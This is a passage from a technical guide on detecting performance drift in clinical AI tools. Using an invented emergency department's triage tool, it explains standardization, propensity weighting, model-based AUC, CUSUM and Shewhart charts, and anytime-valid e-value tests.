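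## Adjusting the baseline to the current patients

An expected figure is the figure an unchanged tool should produce on the current patients, calculated from the baseline. If the observed figure matches it, the change in patients is enough to explain the movement since the baseline. If the two differ by more than chance allows, something other than the recorded mix of patients has changed. The simplest way to calculate an expected figure takes a few lines of arithmetic, while the other methods need individual patient records and some statistical help.

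### Expected figures by group

Standardization keeps each group's baseline rate and changes only the sizes of the groups:

expected rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of current patients × group's baseline rate)

In the invented department's older quarter, 60% of patients are under 65 and 40% are 65 or over. At baseline the tool marked 11.6% and 34.5% of these groups urgent, so the expected share is

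0.6 × 11.6% + 0.4 × 34.5% = 20.8%

The department observed 20.8%, so the new mix of ages accounts for the whole rise from 16.2%.

For sensitivity, the shares are again of critically ill patients, and the expected 78.5% also matches. For positive predictive value, the shares would be of patients marked urgent.

The same check exposes the fault that the department's raw figures hid when a new unit took most of its older patients:

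| | Baseline | Expected with the new mix | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share marked urgent | 16.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 86.9% | 83.8% |
| Critically ill, marked routine | 66 | About 32 | 39 |

The share marked urgent gives nothing away, because the fault removes only seven or eight urgent marks in a whole quarter. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard formula that splits a change in average performance in this way:

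observed − baseline = (expected − baseline) + (observed − expected)

For sensitivity, the new mix added 5.2 points and something else took away 3.1, leaving a rise of 2.1.

An expected figure also has a margin of error, because the baseline rates came from a limited number of patients. The margin is about 4 points for the 86.9% and about 6 points for the 3-point gap. One quarter's figures therefore can't prove that the tool has a fault, but they are a good reason to read the records of the older patients it missed.

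Standardization assumes that the current patients in each group are like the baseline patients in that group. Narrower groups make this more plausible, but each one contains fewer patients. Dividing the department's patients by two age groups, two sexes, arrival by ambulance or not, and ten main complaints makes 80 groups, with an average of only four or five critically ill baseline patients in each, so the sensitivity calculated for a typical group would be very imprecise.

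### Weighting the baseline patients

Instead of sorting patients into groups, the department can count each baseline patient more or less heavily, so that the baseline as a whole resembles the current patients:

weight = share of current patients who are of this kind / share of baseline patients who are of this kind

For the quarter with more older patients, each younger baseline patient gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and each older one gets 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The 928 younger patients marked urgent at baseline then count as 696 and the 690 older ones as 1,380, for a total of 2,076 out of 10,000, or 20.8% again. Weighting and standardization always give the same result when there is only one characteristic.

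Weighting costs precision, because the result leans on fewer people. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here is 10,000² / 12,500, or 8,000. The 360 critically ill baseline patients shrink to an effective 304.

When there are many characteristics, a membership model can supply the weights. This is a model that predicts which period a patient came from. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, proposed it for comparing the patients on whom researchers built a model with those on whom they tested it. The department would put its baseline and current patients in one file and estimate, for each combination of characteristics, the probability m that a patient belongs to the current period. Then

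weight = m / (1 − m) × (number of baseline patients / number of current patients)

Of the 6,000 older patients in the combined file, 4,000 are current, so m is 2/3 and the weight is 2, as before.

The membership model's AUC is a useful measure of how much the patients have changed. An AUC of 0.5 means the model can't distinguish between the two periods. Debray and colleagues used this measure with a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which they built on 1,295 patients in primary care and tested on three other sets of patients. The membership AUC was 0.56 for one set, where they judged the patients to be largely the same kind as in the original set, and 0.71 and 0.68 for the others. In the invented department, where the share of older patients has doubled, a membership model using only the two age groups would have an AUC of 0.60.

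The membership AUC can be high even when the tool hasn't got worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found a membership AUC of 0.70 between Australian patients from 2016–2017 and those from the next six years, but the admission model still ranked patients as well as before.

The choice of characteristics matters more than the choice of software. Debray and colleagues include the outcome in their membership model to measure overall similarity. A department that wants to calculate weights should normally leave the outcome out, because the weights would otherwise hide a real change in how often similar patients are ill. It should also leave out the tool's score, or a fault that shifted the scores would count as a change in the patients.

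There is an exception when the disease causes the signs that the tool detects and the only change is that the disease has become more common. An example is moving the earlier stroke tool from the general hospital, where 20% of scanned patients have had a stroke, to the stroke centre, where 50% have. Weighting the old patients by what is on their scans would give an expected positive predictive value of 69%, the same as before. The stroke centre would observe 90% and might conclude that the tool had changed. The correct weights depend on the outcome. They are 2.5 for each old patient with a stroke and 0.625 for each without, which gives the correct value of 90%. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, note that their weighting method can use the outcome in this way. Van Amsterdam's theorems imply that the analyst has to decide what caused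 what before choosing the weights.

Weights can also be wrong because the membership model is too simple. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) applied this kind of weighting to eight blood-clot models in 12 datasets. The weighting made the AUCs more alike, so some of the earlier variation had come from differences between the patients. But in a simulation, the weights gave unbiased results only when the membership model allowed for curved relationships and the two populations overlapped. A model that treats each extra year of age as having the same effect could therefore give biased results. An easy check is to compare the weighted baseline with the current patients; if their average ages or shares of ambulance arrivals still differ, the weights are wrong.

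### The AUC to expect on new patients

An AUC can't be standardized by averaging the AUCs of separate groups, because it also depends on pairs of patients from different groups. If the tool gives each patient a predicted risk, an alternative is the model-based c-statistic, which is the AUC the tool would have on the current patients if all its predicted risks were right.

Consider two patients with predicted risks of 30% and 5%. If those risks are right, the chance that only the first is ill is 0.30 × 0.95, or 28.5%, and the chance that only the second is ill is 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5%. So when exactly one of them is ill, it is the one with the higher score 89% of the time. The model-based c-statistic does this for every pair:

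model-based c = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)cᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted risks of two different patients, and the sums include each pair in both orders. The term cᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if pᵢ is lower. Nieboer and colleagues get the same result by simulation: they give each patient a random outcome based on the predicted risk, calculate the AUC, and repeat this at least 100 times.

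Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* that the calculation uses no observed outcomes. A hospital can therefore calculate the expected AUC straight away and compare it with the observed AUC once the outcomes are known. The difference between the original and expected AUC is the effect of the new patients, and the difference between the expected and observed AUC reflects errors in the predicted risks.

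For the two brain-injury datasets described earlier, SLIN and SKB, the comparison looks like this:

| | SLIN | SKB |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the original data | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Model-based c-statistic | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Observed AUC | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Change due to case mix | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Change due to model error | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| AUC after refitting the model | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Only the SKB result is a reason to worry about the model. Refitting the model to the SKB patients' data raised the AUC to 0.72, recovering about half of the shortfall. The remaining shortfall suggests that age, motor response and pupil reactions predicted survival less well in these patients than in the original ones. The test for a change in AUC that Nieboer and colleagues criticize flagged SLIN but not SKB.

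The model-based AUC already allows for the mix of patients, so a gap between it and the observed AUC points to the model's risks. It is easy to attribute the gap to case mix instead, as de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) did in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*. They tested a model of recovery from a type of brain haemorrhage on 14 datasets, and in one of them the observed AUC was 0.52 and the model-based AUC was 0.78. Their calibration results also point to the model's risks. The calibration slope in that dataset was 0.10, when 1 is ideal, which means that the predictions were almost unrelated to the outcomes.

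They made the opposite mistake with a trial that admitted only patients in good condition. The observed AUC fell from 0.77 in the original data to 0.71 in the trial, and they attributed the drop to poor calibration. But the model-based AUC for the trial was 0.68, so the similarity among the trial's patients was enough to explain the drop.

The method assumes that the model's predicted risks were accurate at baseline. If a model was overconfident from the start, its model-based figure will always be too high, so the hospital should also calculate the gap at baseline and check whether it has grown. If a tool gives a score from 0 to 100, someone must first convert the scores to risks by working out how often patients with each score turn out to be ill. The invented triage tool gives only "urgent" or "routine", so its department can't use the method.

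An observed AUC is also unreliable in a small hospital. Van Klaveren and colleagues suggest correcting each hospital's predicted risks with its own outcomes, while pulling the corrections towards the average for all hospitals, and then calculating the model-based AUC. In simulations of 40 centres with 200 patients each, this reduced the typical error in the AUC from 0.047 to 0.028. The method might appeal to a manufacturer with many small customers, but at the worst centre, where the true AUC was 0.66, it overestimated the AUC by 0.05 on average. Since a main purpose of monitoring is to find such centres, the manufacturer should look at the uncorrected figures too.

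### Patients the baseline does not cover

None of these methods can provide information about patients that the baseline lacks. Suppose a dialysis unit opens near the invented hospital and sends the department 300 dialysis patients a quarter, when the baseline quarter included only four. Each of the four would get a weight of 75. If one was critically ill and the tool missed that patient, the expected figures would count the miss 75 times. These four large weights would also reduce the effective sample size of the whole baseline from 10,000 to about 3,100.

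A few very large weights are therefore a sign that adjustment has failed. Capping them makes the result more stable, but then the weighted baseline no longer resembles the current patients. If the baseline had included no dialysis patients, there would be no large weights, so the department also has to look for current patients whom the membership model places in the new period with near certainty.

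Cai and colleagues deal with this by comparing the two periods only on the kinds of patient common to both. If p(x) is how common a kind of patient was at baseline and q(x) is how common it is now, they weight both periods towards a shared population in proportion to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The shared population includes almost no patients of any kind that is rare in either period. Cai and colleagues split the change in performance into three parts: the change from moving from the baseline patients to the shared population, the change in results within the shared population, and the change from moving from the shared population to the current patients. If the third part is large, the model does badly on kinds of patients that were rare or absent at baseline, and Cai and colleagues suggest collecting data on them.

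The department could make a simple adjustment by leaving dialysis patients out of the comparison and reporting their results separately. *Targeted validation* uses the term "validation gap" for a mismatch between the patients in a test and the patients a model now serves. Calculation can't close such a gap, so the department has to test the tool on dialysis patients to find out how well it works for them.

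### Differences nobody recorded

Adjustment works only for characteristics in the records, which may not show, for example, whether a patient came from a nursing home. Suppose the tool catches 60% of critically ill patients from nursing homes and 80% of other critically ill patients aged 65 or over. At baseline, a quarter of the critically ill older patients came from nursing homes, so the sensitivity for the whole group was 75%. If their share rises to half, sensitivity falls to 70% although the tool has not changed.

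A department that recorded age but not where patients lived would still expect the tool to catch 75% of critically ill older patients. In the older quarter, which had 400 of these patients, the department would expect 100 misses but find 120. The age-adjusted comparison would wrongly suggest that the tool had a fault.

The arithmetic also gives a way to test such explanations:

fall in sensitivity = change in the unrecorded group's share × difference in sensitivity between the groups

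Here that is 25% × 20 points, or 5 points. If sensitivity among older patients had dropped by 15 points instead, nursing-home residents would have had to rise from 25% to 100% of the critically ill to explain the drop. A doctor in the department would know that this hadn't happened. The analyst can't rule out every unrecorded difference, but can work out how large one would have to be to explain the drop and ask whether staff could have missed it.

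The department may be able to use addresses to identify nursing-home residents after the fact, including those in the baseline. The adjusted comparison would then show no fault in the tool, but also that it has been missing two in five critically ill residents all along, which is worse than the department's limit for older patients.

### When testing or coding changes

Patient records reflect how staff measure and record things as well as what the patients are like. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in blood test results for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Clalit had switched to a new testing kit in March, and the patients themselves had not changed. A membership model that used this test would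 have classed the patients as different and given extra weight to baseline patients with the wrong enzyme levels.

The pattern of testing can mislead in the same way. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care using data from 7,762 patients at one institution. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions for later patients there, but gave no clear benefit for 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. How often staff measure something depends partly on how worried they are and partly on local routine. If a hospital changed its routine, weights based on the number of tests could make the same patients look sicker or healthier.

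Including missing values in the weights is especially risky. If a broken feed raised the share of patients with no recorded blood pressure from 2% to 20%, each baseline patient without a reading would count ten times as much. The expected sensitivity would fall along with the observed sensitivity, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. The department should base its weights on characteristics that neither the tool nor the hospital's systems can alter, such as age, sex and where the patient came from.

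The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million veterans for their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the positive predictive value for the top tenth of scores fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020. The veterans' average age was 62.1 in both years and their average number of illnesses barely changed, so adjusting for either would have explained almost none of the drop.

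Most of the fall in positive predictive value can be explained by the outcome becoming less common. The threshold always flags about a tenth of veterans, and the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the score had caught the same proportion of those veterans as before, its positive predictive value would have dropped to about 14.5%. The reason the outcome became less common is less clear. The change came with the pandemic, when people may have avoided hospitals or found it harder to get a bed, and a veteran who stays at home with pneumonia is no healthier than one who is admitted. Several of the inputs that shifted most, such as office visits and past admissions, also measure the use of care, so weights based on them could have made the veterans look healthier than they were. Retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted did not reduce the drift.

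Changes like these may be more common than changes in the patients. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organization. Worse performance was more closely associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patient population. An association in four unnamed systems doesn't establish how often either kind of change causes worse performance, but it is a reason to check the data feed before putting much work into a membership model.

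A shift in case mix can also affect the reference outcome. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that it affects an AI judge as well as the system being graded. If the judge misses more errors in long notes about patients with several illnesses, the note-taking software will seem to improve as the population gets older. Adjusting for age would not correct this, so clinicians have to review some of the new notes themselves.

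### Reporting raw and adjusted figures

Adjusting the baseline can hide a decline in how well a tool serves its patients. In the older quarter, the tool missed 112 critically ill patients, up from 66. Yet every observed figure matches the expected one, so a report containing only adjusted comparisons would show no problem. If the department had set a minimum overall sensitivity of 80%, the tool would have met it at baseline but would now fall short.

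A minimum standard should apply to the raw figure, because it concerns current patients. A limit on how far the tool may decline should apply to the gap between the observed and expected figures. If the raw figure is below the minimum but matches the expected figure, looking for a software fault is a waste of time, and the department should ask whether the tool suits its patients.

Singh and colleagues test separately for harm from a change in the patients and harm from a change in how patients' characteristics relate to outcomes, and treat either as a reason to investigate. They also look within subgroups. In their example, a readmission model is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, but the difference could be much larger for some patients. Their tests check whether the model's performance has got worse by more than a set amount in any subgroup above a minimum size. Clinical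 experts choose that amount and the minimum size beforehand, so that staff don't get alarms about trivial changes.

### When to replace the baseline

Adjusting is the better choice when the department sees the same kinds of patient in different proportions and nothing else has changed. Other changes call for something different:

| What has changed | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|
| The proportions of familiar kinds of patient | Keep it and adjust |
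| A new kind of patient has arrived | Keep it for the others and collect a separate one for the new group |
| The tool's version or threshold | Run the stored baseline patients through the new version, then confirm on current patients |
| The definition of the reference outcome | Recalculate it from the stored records |
| A laboratory test or scanner | Convert the old values if possible, otherwise collect a new one |
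| Performance has fallen and nobody knows why | Keep it |

The last row matters most. If the department replaced its baseline because the tool could no longer match it, the fault would count as normal performance. Someone should have to write down what changed, and when, before a new baseline can take effect.

A new baseline takes time to collect. If 10% of the department's 300 dialysis patients each quarter are critically ill, it will need about ten months to reach the usual minimum of 100 patients with the outcome. Until then, the department could have a doctor review every dialysis patient whom the tool marks routine.

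Sometimes part of the old baseline is still usable. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, all the risks move up or down together, and re-estimating the baseline risk corrects them. In structural drift, the importance of individual characteristics changes, and correcting for this requires re-estimating the whole model. In the registry, a model built on the earlier years still ranked later patients well, and its main error was to predict too many deaths overall. This was true even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods, which suggests structural drift, because the individual changes had partly cancelled out. A hospital whose expected figures come from a risk model should therefore check whether re-estimating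 the baseline risk is enough before it discards the model.

Replacing the baseline repeatedly can hide a slow decline, as a rolling baseline does, even when there is a good reason each time. Suppose the invented department resets its baseline in four successive years, after a software update, a new blood test, a change of threshold and the opening of a new ward. By each reset, sensitivity among older patients has fallen another 3 points, which is well within the margin of error for one quarter. After four years it has fallen from 75% to 63%, which is below the original limit of 65% but only 3 points below the previous year's baseline of 66%. If the department had also moved the limit each time to stay 10 points below the baseline, the limit would be 56% after the third reset and 53% after the fourth.

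The Australian admission study shows how gradual the change can be. The model that was not retrained performed much like the retrained ones in 2018, and the largest differences appeared in 2022 and 2023. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have missed this kind of drift because they followed their models for too short a time.

The department can protect itself by never resetting its minimum standards and by keeping the first baseline, with its patient records, for as long as it uses the tool. At each reset, it should measure the same quarter against both the old and new baselines and record any fall in performance that the change in patients doesn't explain. In the example, it would record four falls of 3 points each, which add up to 12 points even though none would be convincing alone.

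## Deciding whether a change is real

Suppose the invented department had no record of its patients' ages, only two totals. The tool caught 294 of 360 critically ill patients in the baseline quarter (81.7%) and 408 of 520 in the older quarter (78.5%). Before looking for a cause, the department would have to ask whether chance alone could produce a gap of 3.2 points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

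√(0.817 × 0.183/360 + 0.785 × 0.215/520) = 0.027

or 2.7 points. Even if the true sensitivity had been the same in both quarters, a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would turn up about one time in four. One quarter's data therefore can't distinguish this fall from chance, although here the fall was real.

Any rule for raising an alarm can produce false alarms or raise true ones too late. False alarms send staff looking for faults that don't exist, and after a few of them staff may stop looking. When a true alarm is late, the tool keeps missing patients until it is raised. A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but later true ones, and the only way to improve on both is to collect more data or make better use of existing data.

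### Testing for a fall that matters

Dolin and colleagues propose different tests for different jobs. To find out whether the patients or their data have changed, they test for any difference at all. To find out whether the tool has got worse, they test for a fall larger than a tolerance τ, which the hospital sets in advance:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the tool's performance at baseline and M₁ its performance now. The test assumes H₀ unless the data contradict it.

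The choice of test matters most when there are many patients. Suppose a hospital network pools 50,000 critically ill patients from each period, and sensitivity falls from 81.7% to 81.0%. The standard error is 0.25 points, so the fall would be significant in a test for any difference. In the invented department, the same fall would be well within a tolerance of 5 points and would mean two or three more missed patients a quarter. Across the network it would mean 350 more, so the network might reasonably choose a smaller tolerance. Setting either tolerance requires someone to decide how much harm is acceptable, whereas the result of a test for any difference depends on how many patients the network happened to pool.

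In a single department the tolerance test has the opposite problem. With one quarter's data on each side, the department would have to measure a fall of almost 10 points to be confident that the true fall was more than 5. A lack of alarms therefore doesn't demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues describe the test as useful for that purpose. To demonstrate it, the department has to swap the hypotheses and assume that sensitivity has fallen by more than 5 points until the data rule that out. The older quarter's data would not rule it out, because they are compatible with a fall of up to 7.7 points.

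Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define degradation more simply, as measured performance that is below the baseline by more than a set amount. This definition makes no allowance for chance. If the limit were 5 points and the tool's true performance had not changed, the invented department would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, which it could accept. A hospital a tenth the size would have a 29% chance. In both cases, a true fall of exactly 5 points would go undetected about half the time.

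### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A single test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of giving a false alarm. If the department runs a separate test on each week's patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With quarterly tests it is 19%.

Repeatedly testing overlapping data can also produce false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports an experiment on language-model evaluation in which an ordinary test compared recent results with a baseline after every new observation. When nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. In runs with a change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second. Counting those early alarms as detections would make the test look very fast. The data were not clinical, but a hospital dashboard that recalculates a p-value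 every morning has the same flaw.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A department that wants to check for changes more often than this allows needs a method designed for repeated checks.

### Shewhart charts

A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that show how much it normally varies. The oldest type, the Shewhart chart, treats each period separately and usually sets the limits three standard deviations above and below the average. The invented department sees about 120 critically ill patients a month, so the tool's monthly sensitivity has a standard deviation of 3.5 points and the lower limit is 71%.

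If a broken feed cut sensitivity to 50%, the chart would almost certainly show it within a month. But if sensitivity fell by 5 points and stayed there, each month would have only about a 7% chance of falling below the limit, so an alarm would take more than a year on average. The chart compares each month with the limit separately, so several poor months in a row don't trigger an alarm if each stays above the limit.

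Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend Shewhart charts for isolated errors. For lasting shifts, they suggest CUSUM charts or moving-average charts that give recent results more weight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* compares Shewhart and CUSUM charts in a simulated CT service that collects 100 images a day. In the second month, the share of images unlike those the model was built for rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. The Shewhart chart, with limits at three standard deviations, raised one on day 34, but staff could easily have dismissed it as a one-off because most later days were back inside the limits.

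### A risk-adjusted CUSUM, patient by patient

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of departures from what was expected, and signals when the total crosses a set limit. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, set out the risk-adjusted version for deaths after surgery. To monitor the triage tool's sensitivity, the department can replace deaths with misses and include only critically ill patients. After patient t, the total is

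Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + mₜ), starting from X₀ = 0

and the patient's score is

mₜ = log[1 / (1 − pₜ + R·pₜ)] if the tool caught the patient

mₜ = log[R / (1 − pₜ + R·pₜ)] if the tool missed the patient

Here pₜ is the expected chance of a miss, taken from the adjusted baseline, and log is the natural logarithm. R is the size of change that the chart is designed to find. A common choice is R = 2, which means a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds would raise the miss rate from 10% to 18% for younger patients and from 25% to 40% for older patients. The rise for older patients is the same fault that didn't show in the department's totals when most of its older patients moved to another unit.

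With p = 10%, the term 1 − p + 2p is 1.1, so a catch subtracts log 1.1, or 0.10, and a miss adds log(2/1.1), or 0.60. With p = 25%, a catch subtracts 0.22 and a miss adds 0.47. Missing a younger patient adds more because the tool should rarely do it. Ten invented patients might go like this:

| Patient | Age group | Result | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 65 | Caught | −0.10 | 0 |
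| 2 | 65 or over | Caught | −0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 65 or over | Missed | +0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Under 65 | Caught | −0.10 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 65 or over | Caught | −0.22 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 65 or over | Caught | −0.22 | 0 |
| 7 | Under 65 | Missed | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 65 or over | Missed | +0.47 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 65 or over | Caught | −0.22 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 65 or over | Missed | +0.47 | 1.32 |

The tool missed four of these patients when about two misses were expected. A run like this is common, so any sensible limit would be well above the total of 1.32.

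The CUSUM total can't go below zero, so a good year can't offset later bad results and hide a fault. Surgeons often use a simpler chart, the VLAD, which adds up expected minus observed deaths and has no such floor. Steiner and Woodall simulated a surgeon who had a 10% death rate until patients 94 to 99 all died. At patient 100, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run, while the VLAD was over its limit in 32% of runs. They suggest showing staff the VLAD, which is easier to read, and running the CUSUM in the background to raise alarms.

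The department also has to allow for misses it never hears about. If it audits 500 of the 1,310 older patients marked routine, it should find about 19 of the 50 misses, along with all 150 catches. The expected miss rate among these 169 patients is 11%, and using 25% as the expected rate would make the tool look better than it is. R can stay at 2, because doubling the true odds of a miss also doubles the odds in the sample.

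### Setting the limit

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. The average number of patients until that happens is the in-control average run length. In Steiner and Woodall's example, with a 5% death rate, a limit of 2.9 gives an average run of about 1,300 patients. For the invented department's baseline patients, a standard approximation gives these figures:

| Limit | Critically ill patients per false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Critically ill patients needed to detect doubled odds |
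|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 460 (4 months) | 96% | 50 (under 2 weeks) |
| 4.5 | 2,600 (22 months) | 42% | 85 (3 weeks) |
| 6.8 | 27,000 (19 years) | 5% | 140 (5 weeks) |

Raising the limit from 2.9 to 6.8 makes false alarms about 60 times rarer and delays a true alarm by about three weeks, during which the faulty tool would miss about ten more patients. Most departments would probably accept that trade, because staff would soon start ignoring an alarm that went off every four months. These delays assume that each outcome is known immediately, so any wait for diagnoses or record reviews would add to them.

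The average run length can mislead. With a limit of 4.5, false alarms are 22 months apart on average, but the department still has a 42% chance of getting one in the first year. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, therefore prefer to start from the chance of a false alarm that a hospital can tolerate, and find the limit by simulation:

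1. Draw a year's worth of patients from the baseline and give each one a random result at the expected rate.
2. Calculate the running total for the whole year, with no limit.
3. Record the highest point it reaches.
4. Repeat this many times (they used 100,000 runs) and, for a 5% chance of a false alarm, choose the limit that 95% of the highest points stay below.

Small changes are hard to find even with a good limit. When Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise in the death rate from 10% to 12.5%, only 12% of their CUSUM charts were over the limit 100 patients later. Designing the chart for a change of that size raised the figure to 15%.

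### What a new mix of patients does to the chart

Suppose an analyst ignores age and applies the baseline's overall miss rate of 18.3% to everyone. In the older quarter, with 520 critically ill patients, the analyst would expect 95 misses and find 112. A running total of observed minus expected misses would rise by 17 over the quarter, even though the tool is not at fault. If the analyst uses each age group's own rate, the expected number is 12 + 100 = 112, and the rise disappears.

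Steiner's scores would also produce more false alarms without the adjustment. With p fixed at 18.3% and a limit of 4.5, the rate would rise from about one every 21 months to one every three or four months.

Risk adjustment doesn't entirely remove the effect of the patient mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, studied this with records of 6,994 heart operations at a UK hospital. With the limit set to give one false alarm per 7,500 patients, an artificial high-risk mix raised the rate to one per 4,342, even though the chart used the correct risk for every patient. High-risk patients have larger effects on the chart's running total, so it varies more. Real changes in the hospital's mix from year to year had a much smaller effect, with one false alarm per roughly 6,700 to 8,000 patients, but the rate for individual surgeons ranged from one per 6,063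 to one per 10,759.

The same property makes real faults quicker to find in high-risk patients. After Wittenberg reset each chart to one false alarm per 7,500 patients, the charts took an average of 142 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death in the high-risk mix and 296 in a low-risk mix. A department whose patients have changed a lot should therefore rerun the simulation that set its limit, as well as update the expected rates.

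### Results from real hospitals

Wittenberg calculated the delays of 142 and 296 patients for artificial mixes of patients and an assumed change in performance. In a working hospital, the delay before an alarm is hard to measure because usually nobody knows what day the tool got worse.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, used a type of CUSUM chart to monitor a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Using records from a group of hospitals, they checked whether patients with a given predicted risk still had the outcome as often as before. When they left the model unchanged, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. A change in the share of high-risk patients would not have been enough to set off the alarm, because the chart tracked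 outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. But the pandemic could have altered both patients and their care, and the alarm doesn't show which was responsible.

A chart that shows no signal is harder to interpret. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a silent run of a model that predicts blood-culture results in an Amsterdam emergency department. They plotted monthly results for 3,035 visits over a year on Shewhart-type charts. The share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its control limits, but the model's AUC did not, and they concluded that the model's performance was stable.

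The data don't fully support that conclusion. The monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 and stayed within the limits, so a lasting drop from the average of 0.78 to 0.70 could have gone unnoticed for months. Each month had about 250 visits and only about 34 positive cultures. AUC is also a coarse measure and slow to show a change, as Feng and colleagues warn in the readmission study described earlier. It has to be calculated on batches of patients, so it can't be used in a chart that updates after each patient.

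Small numbers are an even bigger obstacle in German hospital quality assurance, for which Hubig and colleagues developed their method. Under the annual review, it could take up to a year and a half to act on a Bavarian hospital's results, so a chart that updated through the year offered a way to act sooner. They simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 patients a year for each quality measure. The chart detected 99% of deteriorations within the year in the best case, which was a large hospital where the odds of a common type of failure tripled. Most of the other combinations had low power, and the smallest hospitals usually got no alarm. For a hospital that size, reading the record of every missed patient is a better use of time than a chart.

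### Tests that allow looking at any time

An anytime-valid test keeps the false-alarm rate within its set limit no matter how often someone checks the results. Many of these tests use an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed.

One way to understand an e-value is as the winnings from a fair bet. The department starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the tool has got worse. It multiplies the stake by 1.82 whenever the tool misses a critically ill younger patient and by 0.91 whenever it catches one. For older patients, the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.8. If the tool is working as expected, the average multiplier for a younger patient is

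0.10 × 1.82 + 0.90 × 0.91 = 1

and the average for an older patient is also 1, so the department can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes, then limits the chance that the stake will ever exceed 1/α to at most α. With α = 5%, the department raises an alarm when the stake passes 20. After the ten patients in the table above, it would be 2.5.

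The multipliers are the CUSUM scores before taking logarithms, and *WATCH* (2025) traces the method to a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Unlike the CUSUM total, the stake has no floor, so after a year without faults it would have shrunk to almost nothing. If the odds of a miss then doubled, the stake would take about 11 months to recover and reach 20. Statisticians have ways to reduce this problem, but a permanent guarantee usually means a slower response to late changes.

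*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) shows how long PITMonitor, an anytime-valid test of calibration, can take to detect a change. On one type of gradually spreading drift, it raised an alarm in 96.2% of runs, but only after 1,919 observations on average. A department that knew the outcomes of 770 patients a week would wait two and a half weeks for that many observations, while a clinic with 50 patients a week would wait about nine months. PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so staff have to check whether it has become better or worse.

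In the *Who Drifted* experiment, an anytime-valid test kept false alarms within its set limit and detected every type of change, given enough checks. A calibrated version of an older method closely related to CUSUM also controlled false alarms but missed a subtle real change. For the invented department, an anytime-valid test may work best for a question with an end date, such as whether a new software version is worse during its first three months. A CUSUM is better suited to monitoring that lasts years.

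### Many charts at once

If the department tracks four measures in each of five patient groups, it has 20 charts. If each chart has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20 and allows each chart 0.25%. On the department's main chart, this would raise the limit from 6.8 to about 9.8 and the average time to detect doubled odds from five weeks to seven and a half. The delay would be longer on the subgroup charts because they have fewer patients.

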